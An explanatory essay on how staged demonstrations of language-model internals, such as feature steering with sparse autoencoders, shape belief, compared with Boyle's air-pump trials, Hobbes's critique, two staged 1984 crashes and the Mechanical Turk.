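# How staged demonstrations shape expert and public belief about AI model internals

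## What a demonstration of a model's internals is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Today it mainly studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone can read the text that goes into such a model and the text that comes out, but the model gets from one to the other through an enormous amount of arithmetic that was learned in training, not written by engineers. Model internals are the numerical states and computations involved in that process. Researchers often present them through demonstrations, which are a few prepared examples in which, for instance, someone increases one internal quantity and the model's answers change in a striking way. How much such a demonstration should persuade people is an old question in the history of science.

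The issue has become pressing in AI because developers now want to base safety decisions on what they find inside their models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had moved away from its long-term aim of taking models apart completely and towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a person who reads only the written reasoning will miss more.

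### From activations to steering

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which calculates new lists from the ones it receives. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. Activations in real models are thousands of numbers long, but three numbers are enough for an example.

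Suppose that a model's activation at some middle layer is (2, 1, 3) after the words "I am so sorry about" and (1, 4, −0.5) after "The invoice is due". Researchers have noticed that activations lean in a certain direction when the text contains an apology, and they write that direction as (0.6, 0, 0.8). To measure how far an activation leans that way, we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. The apology gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the invoice gives 1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0 + (−0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2. A direction that researchers associate with a concept is called a feature, and 3.6 and 0.2 are this feature's strengths on the two texts. The geometry alone doesn't establish which concept the direction represents. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature as a purely geometric object whose meaning needs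 separate evidence.

To find features in bulk, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few features at a time. It works in two steps. An encoder calculates a strength for every feature in its stock and sets negative values to zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up, along with a fixed offset. In the toy case (with an offset of zero), the apology feature at strength 3.6 and another feature, (0, 1, 0), at strength 1 give (2.16, 1, 2.88), which is close to the true (2, 1, 3) without matching it. Training pushes down the total of two penalties:

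‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, the s terms are the strengths (for directions of length one), and λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. Because the penalty applies to every active feature, most strengths end at zero. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking over the texts on which it is strongest and identifying what they have in common.

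Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three sparse autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. That was an achievement at that scale, but it left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

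An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes. Steering is an intervention that strengthens or weakens a feature while the model writes. Adding 5 times the apology feature's direction to the invoice activation steers the toy model towards apology: (1, 4, −0.5) + (3, 0, 4) = (4, 4, 3.5). The feature's strength rises from 0.2 to 5.2. The later layers compute from the altered activation, so a reply about an invoice may now open with an apology. Anthropic demonstrated steering publicly with *Golden Gate Claude*, strengthening a feature for the San Francisco bridge until the replies began to centre on the bridge.

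### Showing and testing

From here on, "demonstration" means a prepared showing, to an audience, of an effect its makers already know how to produce. In a systematic evaluation, researchers instead fix the cases, measures and comparison conditions in advance and report failures along with successes. Both can use the same model and steering code, but they differ in how researchers choose the cases.

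People who make a demonstration look through many features, prompts and strengths and keep the ones that show the effect clearly. This is honest as long as they disclose it, as Templeton and colleagues do. They introduce their method with four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and state that they picked these for their straightforward interpretations and that the four do not represent the rest. At that point they aim only to show that interpretable features exist. They use a random sample to assess how interpretable features are in general.

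*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) takes the other approach. It scores 90 sparse autoencoders on how readable their features are and on how well those features steer a model, then compares the two rankings. The rank correlation is about 0.298, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the more readable autoencoder in a random pair is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Examples of readable features that steer well could not have shown this, no matter how many were collected.

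Systematic evaluation is also limited, because it can only include cases its designers have thought of. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes an example involving CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. One apple was enough to prove that the failure existed, but explaining it took a wider investigation, which found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

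Berry and Popescu (2023), in *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments*, draw a related distinction in physics between experiments whose result nobody knows in advance, such as the search for merging black holes, and experiments that aim to confirm a result already predicted by a well-established theory. If a demonstration experiment fails, physicists conclude that they modelled the set-up wrongly or that their instruments were too insensitive, and they repeat it until it gives "the correct result". Berry and Popescu value this work because it brings theory to life and its failures guide the design of better instruments, but they think physicists often conflate the two kinds of experiment.

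The comparison with AI holds only in part. A physicist can discard a failed run because quantum mechanics supports the prediction. The makers of a steering demonstration know their result in advance only because they saw it in rehearsal. They have no comparably established theory that predicts it, so when they discard a failed run, they may be discarding evidence against their own claim.

The theory behind sparse autoencoders is still unsettled. Much of their appeal comes from superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons (single units that each output one number) and so puts unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A well-known piece of evidence was a circuit in an image model in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects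 that reading. This single striking example helped set the direction of the field, yet Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, writes that it was the only one they showed and "the only one I ever saw".

Researchers also dispute the replacement theory, so they do not yet agree on what the parts of a model are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model and saw its prediction error rise by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons on each token, from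 about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

### Six claims

Suppose a laboratory invites journalists to watch it steer a chatbot. A researcher asks when an invoice is due, and the reply gives the date. The researcher turns up the apology feature and asks again. This time the reply contains three apologies before the date. The journalists might take this as support for any of six claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

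1. Occurrence: the effect happened. In this run, with this question and this setting, the steered chatbot produced apologies.
2. Reliability: the effect happens dependably. Apologies appear in, say, 83 replies out of 100 when the questions are new and nobody has picked them for the purpose.
3. Causation: the internal state causes the effect. A push along this direction brings out the apologies, and an equally large push in a random direction does not.
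4. Description: the state works as its makers describe it. The feature has to do with apology, and not with customer-service politeness in general or merely with the word "sorry".
5. Prevalence: the same thing is common in ordinary use. When customers receive apologies from the chatbot and nobody is steering it, this feature is usually what produces them.
6. Meaning: the effect has the wider significance that people give it. The chatbot regrets something, or intends to placate the customer, or has feelings.

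The claims are in order of how much evidence they usually need. The order is not strict, since a laboratory might learn that a feature causes most of a model's everyday apologies while still describing that feature wrongly.

An honest record of one success is enough to show that something can occur, and it refutes anyone who held that it could not be done. Showing that it happens reliably takes much more evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn activations into written descriptions and a second to turn the descriptions back into activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, which the model would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's state at the end of that first line already mentioned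 a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state at that one point. The second line then ended most often in "mouse" or "house". This shows that the steering can work, but the researchers also report that it worked only about half the time and that some of the successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

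A causal claim needs a control condition, a comparison case in which the effect should vanish if the proposed explanation is right. The random push in the list is one. Joshi and colleagues work through the case of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Researchers who can predict refusals from the activations at some layer can conclude only that the information is present there. If changing the activations changes the refusals, they can conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new tricks for getting round it. Establishing what would have happened on one particular prompt, had its activations been different, takes stronger evidence still.

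A description of a model's internals can be plausible but wrong. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and examined two features that were active on the question. Judging by the texts that activated them, both appeared to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the codes programmers use for colours. On a question about the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. Labelling this feature "green" was plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation describes what the internal state really does in producing the output.

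Goel and colleagues had told the features apart by which later features each one feeds into, and they then tested that method on ten groups of lookalike features. Another model had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the additional information. This improvement is much less decisive than the grass example would suggest.

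Steering provides the weakest evidence about prevalence, because the researcher sets the strength by hand. In the toy model, a real apology brought the feature to 3.6 and the intervention pushed it to 5.2, a level that ordinary text might never produce. As for meaning, Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Similarly, a chatbot trained on text full of apologies could well contain a feature that produces them whether or not it regrets anything, so the journalists could accept all the other claims and still have no reason to believe it feels remorse.

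People who have thought about public experiments disagree over how far down this list a demonstration can take its audience. Some hold that a demonstration can create shared knowledge, even among people who only read a detailed report of it (the historian Steven Shapin calls such reading virtual witnessing). Robert Boyle's experiments in seventeenth-century England best represent this position. Sceptics reply that a demonstration mainly shows its maker's control over the apparatus, the occasion and the choice of what to show. Others conclude from the investigation of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, that only controlled testing reveals the mechanism, however many honest witnesses have watched the performance.

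## Boyle's case for public demonstration

In 1660, Robert Boyle published a book about 43 trials with a new machine for pumping air out of a glass vessel. He wanted readers to accept his account of the trials, although almost none of them had been there and few would ever see such a machine. His methods of persuading them make up the best early case that a public demonstration can produce knowledge as well as entertainment.

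Philosophers of the time used the word "demonstration" for a proof like those in geometry, which compels anyone who follows it to agree. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, describes how Boyle and other English experimenters gave up hope of such certainty in physics. They compared nature to a clock. An observer can be sure what hour the hands show, but several arrangements of wheels could be moving them. Boyle therefore asked for firm agreement only about what an experiment had produced, which he called a matter of fact, and treated most explanations as probable at best. He mainly wanted to establish that an effect had occurred, which corresponds to the first of the six claims that journalists might take away from a steering demonstration.

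One person's report of an experiment could be mistaken or dishonest, and Boyle suspected alchemists of describing experiments they had never tried. He responded by increasing the number of witnesses. Shapin identifies three means Boyle used: the apparatus, a very detailed style of written report, and rules for how experimenters should treat each other's claims.

### The apparatus

Robert Hooke, then Boyle's paid assistant, built the pump in 1658 and 1659 with an instrument maker named Greatorex. Shapin and Schaffer (1985) describe it in full in *Seeing and Believing*. The receiver, a glass globe at the top, held about 30 quarts (roughly 30 litres) and had a four-inch opening for inserting objects. Its neck led down through a stopcock into a brass cylinder about 14 inches long and three inches across. A gear and a toothed iron bar moved a tightly fitting wooden piston with a leather top up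 and down inside the cylinder.

Each stroke began with the piston at the top of the cylinder, the stopcock shut and a brass valve plugging a small hole beside the piston. The operator wound the piston down, leaving an almost empty space above it, then opened the stopcock so that air from the receiver spread into the cylinder. He then shut the stopcock, unplugged the hole and wound the piston back up, pushing that air out into the room. Every stroke took more effort than the one before.

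Pumping air out of the receiver was laborious. The cylinder held about 99 cubic inches (π × 1.5² × 14) and the receiver about 1,730. A perfect stroke would leave 1,730 ÷ 1,829, or about 94.6%, of the air behind, and n perfect strokes would leave 0.946ⁿ. Reducing the air to a thirtieth of its original amount would therefore take about 60 perfect strokes, and in practice air leaked back in the whole time. Boyle's team sealed the opening with diachylon, a plaster probably made by boiling olive oil and plant juices with lead oxide, and poured salad oil around the piston. For cracks in the glass, Boyle recommended a stinking paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water.

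Few people could afford an air pump. Shapin estimates that one cost £25, perhaps more, which was above Hooke's annual salary as the Royal Society's curator of experiments. The brother of the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens dropped out of a plan to build one because he feared the expense. Shapin and Schaffer found evidence of about seven pumps at most in the decade after the invention, in London, Oxford, The Hague, Paris and probably Cambridge and Halifax.

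They think this scarcity also helped Boyle. Nobody could check a traveller's story about a new animal in the East Indies, but anyone who wanted to see what the pump did had to come to a particular room and watch alongside other people.

### Mercury and marble

Boyle's favourite among the 43 trials was the seventeenth. In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli had filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury. The column sank partway and stopped, leaving a gap at the top, and philosophers argued for years about what was in the gap and what held the mercury up. Boyle thought that air pressing on the mercury in the dish held it up. If so, removing the air should make the column fall.

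Boyle's team set up a three-foot tube, in which the mercury stood at about 29 inches, and lowered it into the receiver with its dish. Sealing the tube in did not change the mercury's height. The first stroke of the pump brought the mercury down at once, and after about a quarter of an hour it stopped an inch or so above the level in the dish. It rose when they let a little air back in, and climbed above 29 inches when they worked the pump backwards to force in extra air.

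This is good causal evidence because Boyle intervened on the air and could compare the results. Enclosing the tube had no effect by itself, while removing and adding air moved the mercury in opposite directions. Boyle attributed the last inch of mercury to leakage. He declined to say whether the receiver now contained a true vacuum, since he thought no experiment could settle that.

Boyle was not always careful to separate fact from explanation. Shapin and Schaffer point out that he came to treat the "spring" of the air, its tendency to push outwards, as something his trials had proved, while he left the cause of the spring open. He never explained why the spring deserved so much more confidence than any account of its cause.

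In experiment 31 Boyle pressed together two polished marble discs, each about 2⅓ inches across. Such discs stick to each other, and he believed air pressure was the reason. He wetted them with alcohol to improve the fit, hung a four-ounce weight from the lower disc and pumped out the air. He expected the lower disc to drop, but it stayed in place. Boyle reported this as a failure and again blamed the leaks. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes later used the admission against him.

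Boyle's own figures allow a rough check on whether the apparatus was to blame, which matters because an experimenter who can always blame the apparatus never has to give up a theory. In experiment 17, the remaining air could still support about an inch of mercury, a pressure of around half a pound per square inch. Each marble had a face of a little over four square inches, so the same pressure would have pushed the lower one upwards with a force of about two pounds. The disc and its weight together came to less than half a pound. If the pump emptied the receiver equally well on both occasions, the marbles should have stayed together. Readers could not have checked Boyle's explanation this way if his report had been vaguer.

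### Witnesses in the room

Boyle borrowed his standard of proof from the criminal courts. He wrote that one witness is not enough to convict someone of murder, but two of equal credit ordinarily are. Each witness's testimony is only probable, but when the two agree, it is reasonable to suppose that they agree because the thing is true. Together they can provide a "moral certainty" on which a judge may pass a death sentence. Thomas Sprat, who published a history of the Royal Society in 1667, asked why anyone would demand more in science when the Society could offer sixty or a hundred witnesses.

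The argument depends on witnesses making their mistakes independently. If two people each go wrong one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only about one time in a hundred. But if sixty people watch the same pump and a leak produces a misleading effect, all sixty will see it and can honestly sign their names to it. A large audience therefore protects well against lies and careless observation, but much less against a hidden fault or a mistaken explanation.

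The Society wanted signatures from witnesses, and Hooke drew up a procedure for some of those present to sign the register of experiments. Boyle named his witnesses when a trial was especially important or likely to be doubted. For the mercury experiment, he named the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren. He held that a good witness must know the subject and report honestly, which is still a sensible test.

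In practice people judged honesty largely by social rank. Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, gives the example of deep-sea divers, whose accounts of water pressure conflicted with one of Boyle's experiments. Boyle rejected their accounts, partly because he considered them ignorant men whose expectations might influence what they felt. On another occasion he readily relied on divers' accounts.

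The rules of conduct were meant to keep disagreements useful. Boyle wanted experimenters to criticise findings rather than the person who reported them, because he thought insulted people were harder to convince. He also wanted them to be ready to publicly give up positions that turned out to be wrong. At the Society's meetings, speakers addressed the president instead of each other, and visitors noticed that nobody interrupted.

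This politeness made factual reports hard to challenge. In 1667 Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, took a fellow aside for openly disbelieving some foreign physicians' report of a blood transfusion. When the philosopher Henry More denied one of Boyle's results, Boyle answered that the whole Society and the king had seen the experiment, though the king's presence had no bearing on whether the apparatus worked.

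By custom, the Society also distinguished spectators, who only watched, from witnesses, whom it expected to give an opinion on what had happened and help establish it as fact. The Italian courtier Lorenzo Magalotti wrote home in 1668 that he had turned back at the door of a meeting because he wanted to watch without having to give opinions like everyone else. Shapin doubts that Magalotti is wholly reliable, but thinks he understood what the Society expected.

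The air pump had spectators as well as witnesses. When the Duchess of Newcastle saw it in 1667, the diarist Samuel Pepys recorded that she was full of admiration, and nobody seems to have expected more of her. Journalists at a steering demonstration are in much the same position when the researcher chooses the question, the feature and the steering strength. They would come closer to being witnesses if they could ask for a different question, or for steering in a random direction, and then published what they saw.

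### Witnesses on the page

Boyle wanted to reach more people than could watch his experiments in person. In the preface to *New experiments physico-mechanicall, touching the spring of the air and its effects*, he defended the book's great length. Some of the experiments were so new that readers would distrust a short account, and he wanted his nephew, to whom he addressed the book as a letter, to be able to repeat them. He expected that most people never would, given the time, the price of the air pump and the wages of a man to work it. For them, the narratives could serve as "standing Records", clear enough to reason from without repeating the experiments.

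Shapin calls this virtual witnessing. The writing gives readers such a vivid picture of the experiment that they don't need to attend or repeat it. The picture depends first of all on circumstantial detail. In his account of experiment 17, Boyle says he pasted a strip of ruled paper to the tube to measure each fall of the mercury, and that the mercury sank below the end of the strip and spoiled the measurement. Readers don't need these details to follow the argument, but the details make the scene easier to imagine and would be odd things to invent.

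The engravings added to the effect. They were expensive, so Boyle used only a few and had them made carefully. The picture of the pump shows one particular machine, with shadows and cut-away parts, so a reader can find the stopcock or the piston while reading about it. Another shows a dead mouse in the receiver.

Boyle relied on a modest tone to earn readers' trust, since detail can make a scene vivid without making its author trustworthy. He filled his explanations with "perhaps" and "it seems", and kept plain, confident statements for what he had observed. An author's confident statements are easier to believe when he hedges where there is room for doubt. Boyle also left a visible gap on the page between an experiment and his thoughts about it, so that readers could accept the experiment and ignore his thoughts. His rank helped too, since it was hard to suspect an earl's son of working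 for money or advancement when he called himself a drudge.

Boyle's accounts of failed trials reassured beginners whose own experiments went wrong, and suggested to everyone else that he was not hiding inconvenient results.

A dishonest writer could imitate all of these signs of honesty. Even an honest writer can't list every circumstance that might have affected the result, so an absent reader learns only what the writer thought worth describing. A careful reader can still notice a gap. Boyle observed that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote about experiments deep under water as if reporting facts, but never said he had tried them.

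### How well it worked

Boyle's practice was much less public than his theory. According to Shapin, he never named more than three witnesses to an experiment. Sprat's sixty or a hundred was an ideal. Average attendance at the Society was probably no more than about forty, and by the 1670s the Society was cancelling meetings because too few people came. Most experimental work took place in private houses that strangers without connections could not enter, though gentlemen usually could.

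Boyle's technicians did most of the physical work and knew the equipment best, but they hardly appear in the reports. He mostly left them unnamed and mentioned them chiefly when they made mistakes, such as grinding a glass badly or letting a pump explode. Denis Papin was an exception. Boyle credited him with running later air-pump trials, writing them up and even drawing some of the conclusions, but Boyle remained the author. Gentlemen didn't count paid assistants as independent witnesses because they thought a man who depended on wages was not free to say what he thought. Their worry about a conflict of interest was reasonable, but it kept out of the record the people most likely to know how often the machine had failed.

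Audiences at the Society also saw mostly what had already worked. Its members distinguished between trying an experiment, which Hooke did at home, and showing it to the meeting. When one of his showings failed, they told him to practise it by himself and bring it back. These showings were therefore demonstrations in the same sense that a rehearsed run of a steered chatbot is. Later readers could use the signatures in the register to confirm what had happened in the meeting room, but not to find out how many attempts had been made at home first.

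Many of these doubts would have been answered if others had repeated the experiments, but very few people did. In a sequel written in 1668, Boyle said that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two other working engines and one or two new experiments. In a second sequel, published in 1680, he reported very few experiments since then and thought that probably nobody would ever repeat many of his own, which he gave as a reason to describe them in even more detail. The written report, which had begun as a guide to repeating the experiments, was becoming a substitute for doing so.

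Shapin notes that Boyle was not entirely straightforward, because he left out an awkward result from The Hague. In 1662 Huygens removed the air bubbles from a tube of water and put it in the receiver of his own pump in place of mercury. According to Boyle's theory, the column should have fallen as the air came out, but it stayed up. Physicists now explain this by the way water clings to itself and to the glass when no bubbles break the column, but at the time it looked like evidence against the theory.

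Boyle suggested that Huygens's pump leaked. The Society asked Hooke to try the experiment, and when the water stayed up for him as well, its leading members decided that his pump must be leaking too. They were judging the pump by whether it gave the result they expected, so the experiment could not count against their view. Letters did not settle the matter, and the Society changed its mind only after Boyle had seen the effect himself and Huygens had come to London to produce it in front of witnesses. It then treated any trial in which the water fell as badly done. Virtual witnessing had been enough for readers with no strong reason to disagree, but these readers were experts with a theory to defend, and they had to see the effect in person.

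### Historians' doubts

Other historians have challenged much of Shapin and Schaffer's interpretation of this material. John Heilbron agreed that they had picked out important problems, including replication, but he doubted the close link they drew between the Royal Society's politics and national politics. He also noted the lack of a comparison with experimenters elsewhere in Europe. Noel Malcolm and Cornelis Leijenhorst rejected the claim that Hobbes had a political motive for denying that a vacuum could exist. Frank Horstmann accused Shapin and Schaffer of misquoting and mistranslating Hobbes.

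Most of these objections concern Hobbes or English politics, not the history of the pump. Lawrence Principe's bears more directly on Boyle. In *The Aspiring Adept*, Principe argued that many of Shapin and Schaffer's conclusions rest on an inaccurate and partly anachronistic picture of Boyle, who was himself a serious alchemist and kept some of that work secret. This weakens the contrast between the open experimenter and the secretive alchemist, but it doesn't affect Boyle's preface or his admissions about replication, which are in his own words. Shapin and Schaffer also went further than the evidence about witnessing supports when they concluded that people, and not reality, are responsible for what we know. Boyle needed social conventions to persuade others that the mercury fell, but it doesn't follow that those conventions caused the fall.

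### Boyle's demands and interpretability papers

Boyle's first requirement is that a demonstrator give enough detail for an absent reader to check the reasoning. Interactive interpretability papers do this better than he could. The web version of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, lets readers open features that the text never discusses and look through the passages that activate them. The researchers still chose the passages and built the display, so even a reader who explores freely sees only what they decided to include.

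The better papers also disclose failures. The paper that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in Claude's couplet reports a success rate, which is more useful than Boyle's occasional admissions of failure. Competent outside witnesses are harder to find in these papers. The papers normally credit the people who ran the equipment, which Boyle seldom did, but those people are usually the authors. The invited expert commentaries published in July 2026 are closer to what Boyle meant by a witness.

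Boyle's remaining demand is for a recipe that others can use, and in this respect a large commercial model is much like the pump. Anthropic has explained how it trained its sparse autoencoders but has not released Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can follow the recipe on an open model such as Gemma 3, and many do. But if they get a different result, they cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or the two models differ.

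## The sceptical case that a demonstration shows its maker's control

Thomas Hobbes, Boyle's best-known critic, also complained about access. In August 1661, about a year after Boyle's book on the air pump appeared, Hobbes published *Dialogus physicus de natura aeris*, a dialogue in which he questions one of the new experimenters about air. His own theory of air was wrong, but most of his doubts about what an audience could learn from Boyle's pump don't depend on it. Sceptics of public experiment have raised versions of these doubts ever since.

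### Hobbes and the pump

Hobbes's experimenter explains that about fifty men meet every week at Gresham College in London. Hobbes asks whether anyone can come and give an opinion, and the experimenter admits that the meeting place is not public. Hobbes replies that "the master of the place" could then turn the fifty into a hundred if he liked. Shapin and Schaffer, in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, explain that this was damaging because the Royal Society offered the agreement of its witnesses as proof, and someone had chosen those witnesses. Hobbes had the number about right. In December 1660 the Society had capped its membership at 55, not counting barons and anyone of higher rank, though it soon relaxed the limit and had 115 fellows by May 1663.

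He would have objected even if the doors had been open. He argued that unless all the fellows saw an effect at the same moment, some were taking it on the word of the others, as readers of natural history do.

Hobbes also attacked the air pump itself. He believed that air can be divided endlessly into finer parts, so some would always slip between the piston and the cylinder, and the glass receiver would stay full however long anyone pumped. The experimenter objects that when they turned the tap, they heard a sound like air bursting into the cylinder. Hobbes answers that the sound came from air inside the cylinder colliding with air outside. Both men accept that there was a noise, but this does not settle their argument. Adams, in *Natural Philosophy, Geometry, and Deduction in the Hobbes-Boyle Debate*, argues that Hobbes accepted experiments as a way to establish *that* something happens,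 but thought the reason *why* had to come from the geometry of motion.

Some of Hobbes's criticism was poor. Boyle had not claimed that the receiver held a true vacuum. No seal or measurement could rule out air as fine as Hobbes proposed, and his main argument that such air existed was that we can conceive of it. People find out that a pump leaks by using it again and again, but Hobbes thought a long series of experiments was pointless because one phenomenon and careful reasoning should be enough to find a cause.

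But he was right that agreement about an effect does not settle its cause, and the experimenters conceded this when they compared nature to a clock.

### Trying and showing

Hobbes could only guess at what happened before the audience arrived, but Shapin reconstructs it from diaries and minutes. Before showing an experiment to the Royal Society, experimenters tried it, which meant working at it until it did something intelligible, often without being sure what success would look like. Shapin compares the showing to a show trial, in which the court knows the verdict beforehand.

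The difference matters most when an experiment fails. Robert Hooke wrote in his diary that he spent a whole day at home on an experiment with fire and "could not make it succeed". That failure might have been due to clumsiness, bad materials or some unnoticed circumstance, but it might also have meant that the theory was wrong. When a public showing failed, the Royal Society looked for the fault only in the experimenter and the equipment, because everyone assumed the effect was real. Such failures embarrassed Hooke but cast no doubt on the theory.

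Lorenzo Magalotti, the Italian courtier who had turned back at the Society's door, evidently went in soon afterwards, because he described the room in a letter of 21 February 1668. Hooke's experiments stood on a table in the corner until they worked properly, then moved to a table in the middle, where their inventors displayed them and discussion began. Shapin doubts Magalotti partly because a later account placed Arundel House, where the Society was then meeting, inside Gresham College, a mile and a half away. But the Society's minutes support the general picture. They record that in 1666 the Society told Hooke and others to attempt a blood transfusion privately first and to repeat it in public only "in case of success".

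The air pump was kept in Hooke's rooms at Gresham College, and its brittle seals tended to crack on the way to Arundel House. In July 1667 Hooke suggested that a committee come to his rooms instead. It did, but the Society rarely repeated the arrangement. An AI laboratory could do something similar by letting visitors watch the whole search for a good feature, including the features that turn out to do nothing interesting.

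### Two crashes in 1984

The sociologist Harry Collins applied this distinction to modern technology in a 1988 article, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, using two crashes that public bodies staged for an audience in 1984. *The Golem at Large* (Pinch and Collins, 2002) describes both in full.

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent nuclear fuel by rail in steel containers called flasks. It had tested models of them, but critics wanted to know whether a real flask would behave the same way, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*. On 17 July 1984 the Board ran a 239-ton train at 100 miles an hour into a 47-ton flask with walls about 14 inches thick. Some 1,500 people watched from nearby, including opponents of nuclear power, and millions saw the crash on television. The collision wrecked the locomotive. The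 pressure inside the flask, which engineers had set at 100 pounds per square inch, fell by 0.26 pounds per square inch. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said on camera that anyone who still had doubts was "not going to be convinced by anything". The National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* describes the booklet that the Board produced about the crash, *The CEGB Proves its Point*. Discover Magazine puts the cost of the various tests at about £4 million.

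Engineers at the environmental group Greenpeace accepted that the flask had survived, but they disputed what this meant. They said that most flasks then in use had thinner, lead-lined walls, and that the Board had easily broken some of these in private. They also said that the locomotive had a softer nose than many others, which absorbed part of the blow, and that the Board had taken the wheels off the wagon under the flask so that they could not dig into the ground. The wagon had also been placed at the end of the rails, they said, with only smooth earth beyond. Pinch and Collins don't say who was right. Greenpeace withdrew a further charge that British Rail had loosened the bolts holding the engine. When Collins later showed film or slides of the crash to various audiences and asked them for reasons to doubt Marshall, they could rarely think of a technical one.

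The crash made better television, but the flask may have faced a harder test on 6 March, when the Board had dropped it nine metres onto concrete and steel. It would have landed at about 30 miles an hour (√(2 × 9.8 × 9) ≈ 13 metres a second), compared with 100 in the crash. But a locomotive crumples on impact and a rigid surface does not, so in the drop the flask had to absorb nearly all the energy itself. The Railway Magazine reports that it met the international requirements by a large margin, which is useful evidence about the flask.

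The American crash, on 1 December 1984, went wrong in public. The Federal Aviation Administration used radio control to crash a Boeing 720 full of dummies in the California desert. The aircraft carried anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel that the British firm ICI had thickened to stop it turning into a fine, flammable spray on impact. Earlier tests with old aircraft had convinced the organisers that the fuel worked. They set up metal cutters on the ground to tear open the tanks, and expected a small fire at most. But the pilot on the ground lost control, one wing struck first, and a cutter went into a spinning engine. A fireball covered the aircraft, a later fire destroyed it, and popular newspapers dismissed the fuel as a failure.

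ICI's specialists thought the fuel had performed rather well in the crash. They said the first fireball died away within seconds without getting into the cabin, so at least some passengers would have had time to escape. A second fire then started when fuel came in through an open cargo door and cuts in the fuselage. About 9,000 gallons never burned. The scientist who developed the additive remembered that people nearby applauded when the fireball cleared and the fuselage looked intact. Television viewers didn't see this interval, because editors cut from the fireball to the column of smoke. ICI had an obvious interest in this interpretation, and Pinch and Collins suggest several ways it could be wrong. For example, the first fireball might have made the cabin lethally hot, or unburnt fuel might be normal after a major crash.

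Pinch and Collins judge the train crash a superb demonstration of one flask's strength but a mediocre experiment on the safety of nuclear transport. They consider the plane crash a very good experiment, though it failed as a demonstration. Marshall had demonstrated mastery over "a small part of the physical universe" and encouraged the public to draw a much larger conclusion. Pinch and Collins also imagine Greenpeace staging a demonstration in which explosives blow the lid off a flask and scatter dye widely. It would be just as vivid, but no better a test of whether the trains were safe.

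Anthropic's researchers examined two features for "green", only one of which changes the model's answer when suppressed. By suppressing one feature for one audience and the other for a second audience, a presenter could leave them with opposite beliefs about whether researchers had found the model's concept of green.

### The Turk's cabinet

A demonstrator can also control which parts of the mechanism the audience sees. More than 250 years ago, Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside, to impress the empress Maria Theresa. It toured Europe and played Benjamin Franklin in Paris, and after Kempelen's death it beat Napoleon under a later owner, Johann Maelzel. When Kempelen showed audiences the gears and pipes, the chess master moved out of sight. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without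 Explaining*, consider this display the most convincing part of the performance.

Opening the Turk's cabinet answered the suspicion that somebody was inside, and it also showed spectators machinery they could credit with the chess. The machinery was real and they saw it correctly, but they wrongly supposed that it chose the moves. To discover their mistake, they would have had to jam the gears and see whether the Turk went on playing, because looking more closely at the machinery would not have revealed it.

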